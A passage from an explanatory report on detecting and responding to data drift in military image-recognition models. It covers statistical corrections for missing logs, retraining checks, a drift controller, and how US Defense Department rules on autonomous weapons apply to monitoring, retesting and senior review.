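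Analysts could get a more precise estimate by giving the sandy and coastal strata their usual weights of 75% and 25%. The result, 0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 40% = 14.5%, is correct if the lost drones' images were like those of the three that returned, but too low if unusually bad conditions caused both the losses and more flags. Analysts could not have used this method on the first count, because they had no coastal images. They could still have compared the 15 reporting drones with the same 15 a week earlier, which would have shown a rise from 5% to 6%.

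Analysts should therefore report the flag rate for each stratum alongside the number of drones launched, drones recovered, logs received, and images those logs cover. If the share of drones whose logs arrive drops from 95% to 60% along one stretch of coast, a commander should investigate even if the remaining logs look normal.

### Correcting for late logs

The simplest correction is to compare weeks at the same age. If 70% of logs usually arrive within three days, analysts should compare this week's three-day flag rate with earlier weeks' three-day rates, not their final ones.

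Another correction divides each count by the share of logs that has normally arrived by that time. Suppose a fleet's detector flags 600 of 7,500 images from easy waters and 400 of 2,500 from hard waters. The true flag rate is 10%. After a week, 90% of the logs from easy waters have arrived, but only 40% of those from hard waters. The log then contains 700 flags among 7,750 images, so the measured rate is 9.0%.

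Overall, 77.5% of the images have arrived. Dividing both the flags and the images by 0.775 leaves the flag rate unchanged, so analysts have to correct each stratum separately. Dividing the easy counts by 0.9 and the hard counts by 0.4 recovers the full 1,000 flags among 10,000 images, or 10%. This still assumes that late logs resemble early ones from the same waters, which the fleet can check by comparing early and late logs from past missions.

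A slow underwater link could shorten the delay. In its call for mine-hunting drones, the DIU asked for an encrypted link to send sensor data and pictures of the seabed to an operations center while the drone is submerged. Even a link too slow for pictures could carry the counts of images processed and flagged.

### Logs that keep only flagged images

A drone with little storage may keep only the images that its detector flagged. Analysts then can't calculate the flag rate, because 400 flagged images could be 4% of 10,000 or 20% of 2,000. A counter of all the images processed provides the missing total and takes up almost no space. The drone should keep a separate count for each hour or area so that analysts can calculate flag rates for different conditions.

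Retraining also needs examples of the model's confident mistakes, so the drone should keep a random sample of unflagged images too. Suppose it processes 10,000 images, keeps all 400 flagged ones and keeps 96 of the other 9,600, which is 1%. Analysts label all 496 and find 40 errors among the flagged images and 3 among the unflagged. Each unflagged image in the sample represents 100, so the estimated total is 40 + 300 = 340 errors, an error rate of 3.4%. Without the weighting, the rate would seem to be 43 out of 496, or 8.7%. The estimate is still rough, because one more error in the unflagged sample would raise it by one percentage point.

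A standard method called reservoir sampling lets the drone keep a random sample of 96 unflagged images from the whole mission, rather than just its start, without knowing in advance how many images it will process. The drone stores the first 96 unflagged images, then keeps the nth with probability 96/n, replacing a randomly chosen stored one. At any point, every unflagged image so far is equally likely to be in the sample.

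Ships have more storage, but they also send only selected data. Nexithon Technologies' *The Navy Bought Data Plumbing, Not Robots* (2026) reports that a new camera and infrared system for five US destroyers will send curated clips ashore for retraining. Clips that people or software pick because they look interesting can improve a model, but nobody can calculate a flag rate or an error rate from them without knowing what the ships left out.

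### What should turn an alarm into retraining

Retraining a model as soon as monitoring flags a problem can make the model worse. Brower-Sinning, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, described this risk in *Improving Automated Retraining of Machine-Learning Models* (2021). Automatic systems typically refit the old model to new data without determining why it was performing poorly, and they have no informed way to decide how to combine the old data with the new. Brower-Sinning's project aimed to automate three steps that data scientists take before retraining: analyzing both data sets, auditing the model's performance, and selecting the training data. The audit checks, for example, whether new clusters have appeared and how serious the model's misses were.

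For a fleet, four checks should come between an alarm and retraining:

| Check | What analysts do | Reason to stop or wait |
|---|---|---|
| Log and sensors | Look for missing logs, new software, changed thresholds and faulty sonars | A fault explains the rise, so engineers repair it and leave the model alone |
| Labeled sample | Label random flagged and unflagged images and estimate the error rate | The model is still accurate enough |
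| Cause | Compare flag rates and errors across places, missions and drones | Nobody yet knows which conditions the new data should cover |
| New data | Count the independent missions that show the new condition | There are too few to train and test a new model |

If the labeled sample shows a high error rate, people can take over the model's decisions in the affected area while the analysts look for the cause.

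The amount of new data needed depends partly on testing. To measure an accuracy of around 90% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, engineers need about 138 independent images. If each mission supplies ten images and errors within a mission have a correlation of 0.2, that rises to about 387 images from 39 missions. These missions must be separate from those used for training, because if neighboring images of the same mine appear in both the training and test data, the model can do well on the test by recognizing that mine.

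Engineers should also run the old and new models on the same test images. Suppose the new model is right on 30 images that the old one got wrong, and wrong on 12 that the old one got right. Only these 42 images distinguish the models. If the models were equally good, the expected split would be 21 each, with a standard deviation of half of √42, or about 3.2. The result is 2.8 standard deviations from an even split, so the improvement is probably real if the images are independent. The test should also include old conditions, because a model adapted to one cause can do badly elsewhere, as Nazar's fog version did.

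### Corrections from soldiers

Operators' corrections can supply some of the labels. *Detecting Concept Drift in Object Detection Models*, by Garcia-Rubio and Heck, presents a method developed with the US Army Research Laboratory. The method combines images, the model's confidence and human corrections into a "Drift Avoidance Value" for each type of target, such as tanks or people, and alerts users to drift. Unlike a novelty flag, this value can reflect mistakes the model makes with high confidence, if someone notices and corrects them.

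The researchers tested a widely used type of object detector on 200 images and retrained it with the users' corrections. Accuracy improved by 3%. A gain of that size from so few images would be useful, but the evidence for it is weak. If the model was about 80% accurate and the researchers measured this on 200 images, the standard error would be 2.8 percentage points, so the improvement could be due to chance. Corrections can also be a biased sample, because users are more likely to notice a false alarm than a target the model missed.

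### Schedules, alarms and a controller

An armed force can retrain its models on a fixed schedule or in response to change. In *Planning for AI Sustainment*, US Army majors Cruickshank and Kohtz (2024) call these periodic and dynamic retraining. A schedule suits predictable changes, such as the seasons, and makes budgets and staffing easier to plan. But if the force retrains every 90 days and a new type of mine appears at a random time, the next round begins 45 days later on average. Retraining whenever a threshold is crossed is faster, but every false alarm uses as many resources as a real one.

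*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati et al., 2026) proposes a program called Drift2Act that chooses among several responses. It monitors the distance between recent and reference images, the change in the model's entropy and, when labels are available, how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. It uses these signals to estimate the probability of each of four situations: no drift, a change in the inputs, a change in the correct answers, or a change that affects only one subgroup.

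The program then asks for labels on a random sample of recent inputs and calculates an upper limit on the current error rate:

U = observed error rate + margin for chance

If U is at or below a chosen maximum, the controller may use only responses that take few resources, such as adjusting the confidence scores. If U is above the maximum, the controller hands decisions to people and schedules either retraining or a return to an earlier model. A minimum wait between retrainings prevents it from retraining repeatedly.

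The margin shrinks as the number of labels grows. For a single check at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, gives a margin of √(ln 20 / 2n) for n labels. If the observed error rate is 10% and the maximum allowed is 20%, 100 labels give a limit of 22.2%, so the controller would hand over to people even though the model may be working well. With 300 labels, the limit is 17.1% and the model can continue. Drift2Act needs more labels because it uses a wider margin that remains valid through repeated checks.

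Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on a stream of tissue images in which the hospital changed from time to time. They set the maximum error rate at 20% and delayed labels by 50 time steps:

| Method | Total cost | Safety violations | Time to detect drift | Time to recover | Lowest accuracy for any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms with no response | 3.2 | 46 | 22 | 210 | 71% |
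| Abstaining when uncertain | 9.8 | 14 | 24 | 160 | 74% |
| Retraining on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 35 | 96 | 77% |
| Adapting continuously | 58.0 | 3 | 18 | 74 | 79% |
| Controller without the error limit | 18.7 | 7 | 19 | 98 | 78% |
| Full controller | 24.6 | 0 | 20 | 62 | 81% |

The full controller detected drift barely sooner than the alarms, so its advantage came from how it responded. Checking labels also helped. Adding the error limit raised the cost by about a third and eliminated all seven violations. On a stream that switched between photographs, paintings and sketches, the full controller had one violation, compared with 14 for scheduled retraining.

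The comparison leaves out retraining after every alarm, the simple policy a fleet would be most likely to try. The "alarms" method in the table never repairs anything, so its poor result is expected. The comparison also assumes that one retraining costs 12 units and one label 0.05, so a retraining costs as much as 240 labels. Checking 60 labels before each retraining would then cost 3 units and recover that cost if it prevented at least one retraining in four. Labels might cost much more for a force with few mine experts.

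The controller counts handing decisions to people as safe operation, so the model may have been inaccurate at times despite the zero violations. In a minefield, people may not be able to take over quickly, and a drone that stops to wait for them may be in danger.

For underwater drones, the main weakness is the random sample. The error limit is valid only if every recent input has a known chance of being labeled, and images on a missing drone have no chance. In the example of the 20 drones, the controller could certify the model as safe based on the 15 logs from sandy areas while the model was failing along the coast. The fleet would have to calculate a separate limit for each area and treat any area without recent logs as uncertified.

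### The cost of keeping models current

Cruickshank and Kohtz point out that a model for recognizing vehicles from the ground needs retraining whenever the landscape changes or the unit wants to find different objects, which could happen several times in one operation. They estimate the cost of maintaining a system's models as

cost = Σ (price per hour of a task × hours spent on it)

where the sum covers every model, every task and every time that someone performs the task. Suppose one model needs an hour of monitoring a day at $60 an hour, and 40 hours of work by a contractor at $150 an hour for each retraining. Monitoring costs $21,900 a year. Retraining every two months costs $36,000, and retraining every month costs $72,000. If trained service members did the monthly retraining at $60 an hour, it would cost $28,800, plus the cost of their training.

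These prices are invented, but they illustrate why Cruickshank and Kohtz recommend dividing the work. Service members would do the frequent tasks, such as monitoring and routine retraining, while contractors would do the rarer and harder ones, such as designing tests and retraining procedures. The two officers warn that relying on contractors for everything could cost too much and would separate the people who maintain a model from those who use it. Models that contractors run remotely also need a network connection, which a unit in the field may not have. To divide the work this way, a program office has to negotiate rights to the necessary data when it buys the system, since service members cannot retrain a model if the contractor controls that data.

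## From monitoring to renewed testing and approval: US Defense Department rules

Recertification is renewed testing and approval of a fielded system after the system or its conditions of use have changed. It may be needed when a model is retrained, because testers approved the earlier version, or when an unchanged model operates in conditions that nobody tested. The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers weapons, and its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers realistic testing of military AI more generally. Both require monitoring after fielding, but neither sets a flag rate at which a fleet must stop, retest or retrain.

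### Which systems the directive covers

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although it may find and identify them itself.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines, and munitions that an operator guides by hand. It therefore does not cover the sixty reconnaissance drones, or the Navy's mine-hunting drones if they carry no weapons. The same recognition model would come under the directive if engineers built it into an armed drone, even one whose operator picks every target.

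It is less clear how the rules apply when an unarmed drone identifies a vehicle and passes its position to an artillery crew, because that depends on whether the drone's software is part of a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points to a lack of agreement even on the meaning of the central term, "autonomous weapons".

The 2023 text described here may also be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. (The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.) The deadline was September 3, and it is unclear whether the department has issued the update. A week after the order,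 Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary with concerns about a rapid rewrite and asked how the department would limit the risks if a new version compressed testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force.

### Monitoring, retesting and senior review

Three provisions bear on a weapon that is already in service:

| Provision | What sets it off | What must follow | Weapons covered |
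|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A change in the design or the operational environment | More testing, where safety requires it | All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| Testing of changes | Any change to the system after its initial operational test | Tests that critical safety features still work | The same |
| New senior review | A modified version that differs substantially from the approved one | Approval before formal development and again before fielding | Autonomous weapons, with some exemptions |

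The military service or agency that owns the weapon is responsible for monitoring. It must coordinate with the under secretary for research and engineering and with the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees testing under realistic combat conditions. The directive does not prescribe a monitoring method, so the owner could use novelty flags, labeled samples or operators' reports.

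The extra testing has a fairly narrow purpose. It has to give enough confidence that the weapon will still avoid unintended engagements and resist interference by unauthorized parties. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. If snow makes a model mistake civilian trucks for missile launchers, this provision clearly applies. If it instead makes the model overlook real launchers, the weapon becomes less useful but not necessarily more dangerous to bystanders, and the provision may not apply. The flag rate could be the same in both cases, so an owner needs labeled images to know which error has increased.

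The second provision covers changes to the weapon itself, including retraining, even if the new model has the same design as the old one. How much testing a change needs depends partly on how it affects the weapon's operating states. An armed drone might have separate states for searching, tracking and waiting for an operator's approval. Retraining the recognition model doesn't change these states. But if engineers add a safety rule that the drone must hold fire whenever the novelty detector flags an image, they create a new state, and DOT&E can require tests of how the drone behaves in it. If they change which states can follow which, for example by letting the drone attack without waiting for approval, the whole system may need another operational test.

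Separately from testing, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. Before fielding, the officials must verify that the weapon has a monitoring regime for changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures. The reference to data inputs is the closest the directive comes to naming distribution shift.

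A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if it differs substantially in any of these respects:

- its algorithms
- its intended missions
- its intended operational environments
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures expected from an adversary

The difference must also put the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval. The directive does not define "substantially", so the need for a new review depends largely on how broadly officials wrote that approval. A weapon approved for desert would need a new review for use in forest, while one approved for all terrain might not.

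This wording applies to modified weapons, but in a distribution shift the weapon often stays the same while its surroundings change. Another provision partly covers this case by requiring combatant commanders, who direct operations in each region, to use weapons in a manner consistent with their testing, certification and approval. A commander who kept using an unmodified weapon in an environment where it hadn't been tested could violate that rule without triggering a new review. Once engineers retrain the model for the new environment, the weapon is a modified version and the list above clearly applies.

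Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive weapons are exempt from senior review, including supervised systems that shoot down missiles attacking a crewed ship, but the monitoring and testing duties still apply to them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the section on monitoring and testing. A provision summarized in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the defense secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give the reason and expected duration.

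Little is publicly known about how officials apply these rules. When the current version came out, Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it was unclear whether any weapon had ever gone through the senior review, which had existed in a vaguer form since 2012.

### What the testing manual adds

The manual, which took effect in December 2024, generally covers the unarmed drones that the directive leaves out. It applies to AI-enabled systems, armed or not, that the department buys through its acquisition system. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as image recognizers usually do.

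The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The department plans to add both when test procedures mature. So the manual would cover a drone's recognition model but not a language model that processes the flag log and recommends a response. This gap is probably growing, because NSPM-11 requires agencies to make the most advanced AI models broadly available to national security staff.

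The manual's most relevant provision requires the program manager, the official in charge of buying and maintaining a system, to write a sustainment plan that includes "the criteria that will trigger" operational testing after fielding. A program could use this provision to commit itself to a retest based on the flag rate, for example whenever the standardized rate stays 50% above its baseline for two weeks. It could also choose criteria that would rarely be met. The test strategy must include a monitoring plan too, and DOT&E reviews the test documents of programs on its oversight list, so it has a chance to object in those cases.

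Test organizations must also support the evaluation of performance changes, including those that result from model updates or drift. They must "enable timely detection of data drift" and support monitoring of the fielded system. The manual's examples of monitoring tools include automatic alerts, automatic disengagement and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Because these are only examples, a program does not have to install an automatic shutdown.

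Testers must keep an independent set of test images that developers never see and that shares no images with the training data. The set must include both familiar and novel examples, and the manual calls for it to become more comprehensive over time. Testers could add labeled images from each investigated alarm, as long as those images were not used for retraining.

One suggested measure of an adequate test is how closely the test data match the operational environment. The fleet's operators could recalculate this match after an alarm. If most flagged images show forest and the test set contains no forest, the original accuracy figure does not show how well the model performs in forest.

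According to the manual, testers should also allow for two problems in retraining. Training on the same data twice can produce different models, as Rainey and colleagues found with their four radar recognizers. Compressing or converting a model for a particular device may change its behavior, so testers should evaluate the version that will fly.

In 2025, the Pentagon's developmental-testing office, which oversees the tests engineers run while a system is still being developed, published guidebooks on AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The guidebooks advise program offices but do not add legal duties. In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a policy on dependable AI. It is broader in scope than the US directive because it covers AI across defense, including unarmed systems.

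### Fewer testers and new managers

Under the rules, DOT&E sets standards for the data that programs collect after fielding and can direct how much of a changed weapon must be retested. In a May 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its earlier size. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A smaller office can still write standards, but it will have less time to examine whether an alarm from one fleet warrants new tests.

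The Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI is also short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the office had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes another GAO finding, that officials said some AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. A program may therefore have a duty to monitor but no one to carry it out.

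Meanwhile, the department has been reorganizing how it manages its drones. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reports that Hegseth ordered the department to create a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems. In the fall he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that guidance with near-term deadlines followed two months later. Central management could make it easier to pool flags, because one official could require every drone program to keep the same kind of flag log. But an official whose main task is to field drones quickly also has a reason to dismiss an alarm as false.

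Congress may also change the rules. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. It would require weapons to record how they selected targets, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. No such record appears to be public today. If the final law includes the repository, analysts could compare past alarms with what happened afterward and calculate how many were real.

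NSPM-11 also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI, including methods for sustaining high-security systems. Officials had 120 days, until October 3, to submit the methods for review, and will publish them only where appropriate. A program could therefore have to follow unpublished rules on drift.

### One alarm from start to finish

In this hypothetical example, a force has 40 armed drones that can find and attack armored vehicles without an operator's approval, although an operator can stop them. Senior officials approved the drones for use in desert and open farmland. As the front moves north into forest, the flag rate in the northern sector rises from 6% to 15% in two weeks.

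Analysts first check the log. The software and the threshold have not changed for two months, nearly all the logs have arrived, and the rate has risen on every drone in the sector. The rate in the south is still 6%. The cause is therefore unlikely to be an update, a bad lens or missing data.

The commander then restricts only the northern drones. They may search and track, but an operator must approve every attack, using a second source as well as the drone's own picture. Testers have already evaluated this mode, so the switch does not create a new operating state.

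Next, analysts label 300 random pictures of vehicles, one from each of 300 flights over the forest, showing 100 armored vehicles and 200 civilian ones. In the original tests, the model recognized 92% of armored vehicles and mistook 1% of civilian vehicles for armored ones. In the forest, it recognizes 74 of the 100 armored vehicles and mistakes 12 of the 200 civilian ones, or 6%. The 95% confidence interval for the 6% rate is about 3.5% to 10%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the increase from 1%. If the drones see 500 civilian vehicles a day, the model would mistake about 30 of them for targets instead of 5. The directive's monitoring provision is meant to catch this kind of error.

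Engineers retrain the model with images of the forest. Testers then run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that the change has not broken anything that used to work. On new forest images, the model misidentifies 1 of 600 civilian vehicles, so the true rate is probably below 0.8%. But on the desert test images it misidentifies 15 of 600, compared with 6 for the old model. The new model got 12 images wrong that the old model got right, and corrected 3 of the old model's errors. That is 2.3 standard deviations from an even split, so the new model is probably worse in the desert.

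The testers reject it, and the engineers train another version on more desert images. The testers should test that version on fresh images, because each further attempt on the same test set raises the chance that a poor model will pass by luck.

Once a version passes in both environments, officials compare it with the original approval:

| | Original approval | Retrained version | Outside the approval? |
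|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | A network trained on desert and farmland | The same network with new training data | Probably not |
| Missions | Attacks on armored vehicles near the front | The same | No |
| Environments | Desert and open farmland | Also forest | Yes |
| Targets | Armored vehicles | The same | No |
| Countermeasures | Smoke and decoys | Also nets and branches | Possibly |

One substantial difference is enough to require a new senior review, so the drones need one before they can be used autonomously in the forest. If the original approval had covered all terrain, they could probably have returned to full service after testing alone.

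Officials should make this comparison earlier, because the first of the two reviews has to come before formal development. The directive defines that stage by the milestones of ordinary weapons programs, such as the end of the preliminary design phase. A few days of retraining may not include any such milestone, so the due date for the first review is open to interpretation.

The commander can meanwhile keep requiring an operator's approval in the forest, but the directive treats a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. Policy officials would have to decide whether an order to use only the semi-autonomous mode is enough, or whether engineers must lock the autonomous mode, which would itself be a change that needs testing.

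At each step, the binding rules leave a good deal to judgment:

| Step | What the rules require for this weapon | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Check the log | Monitoring for changes in environment, inputs and use | Whether to count flags, and against which baseline |
| Restrict use | Use consistent with testing and approval | Where the restriction applies and how long it lasts |
| Label a sample | More testing if the changed environment calls for it | The sample size and the acceptable error rate |
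| Retrain | Proof before fielding that engineers can reprogram the system quickly | Whether to retrain, keep the restriction or withdraw the drones |
| Run regression tests | Tests that critical safety features still work | Which old tests to repeat |
| Decide on senior review | A new review for a substantial difference outside the approval | What counts as substantial |

For an unarmed fleet the last step would not arise, and the program's own criteria under the manual would determine when to retest.

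### Automatic triggers or human judgment

A program can write its criteria so that an alarm automatically triggers a restriction or a retest, or it can leave the decision to commanders and testers. A commander in the middle of an offensive wants to keep the drones flying, and a program manager may not want to report that a system needs new tests, so both have reasons to put off the decision. Health workers frequently ignored alerts from ESSENCE, which supports this concern. An automatic limit agreed on beforehand is harder to explain away, and it takes effect even if the testing office has nobody free to study the alarm.

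The main argument for discretion is that an automatic rule may withdraw a useful system because of a false alarm. For example, if harmful shifts are rare and only about a quarter of a fleet's alarms are real, a rule that withdraws the system after every alarm would be responding to a false one about three quarters of the time.

Whether withdrawal is worthwhile depends on the costs. Let q be the probability that an alarm is real, L the cost of continuing to use a faulty system and W the cost of withdrawing a sound one. Withdrawal has the lower expected cost when qL is greater than (1 − q)W, which means when

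q > W / (W + L)

If L is three times W, the limit is 25%, so withdrawing the drones after every alarm would roughly break even. Requiring operators to approve attacks for a week has a much smaller downside. If that downside is a tenth of withdrawal's and the requirement prevents nearly all of the same harm, it is worthwhile whenever more than about 3% of alarms are real.

Nobody can calculate these harms exactly in a war. They also depend on what the unit would use instead, because soldiers who identify targets without the drones make mistakes too. A commander may know about the alternative when a fixed rule cannot account for it.

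Automatic withdrawal would also give an adversary a way to ground the fleet. If a 15% flag rate were enough to ground the drones, the adversary could put out decoys for a few days before an attack. Keeping the threshold secret would help only until the adversary noticed when the drones stopped flying.

These considerations favor automatic rules for minor, reversible steps and human decisions for major ones. An alarm could immediately trigger labeling of a random sample and a requirement that operators approve attacks in the affected sector. Commanders and testers would then use the results to decide on retraining or withdrawal. A commander could lift the restriction early but would have to record the reason so that testers could later review the decision. Neither the directive nor the manual requires this arrangement, but a program could write it into its sustainment plan.

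The plan should also include triggers that do not depend on flags. It could require a labeled sample after a move to a new theater, a software update or the discovery of new enemy equipment, and whenever a month has passed without one. Otherwise, a model that fails while remaining confident, as the Air Force's apparently did, would never trigger a retest.
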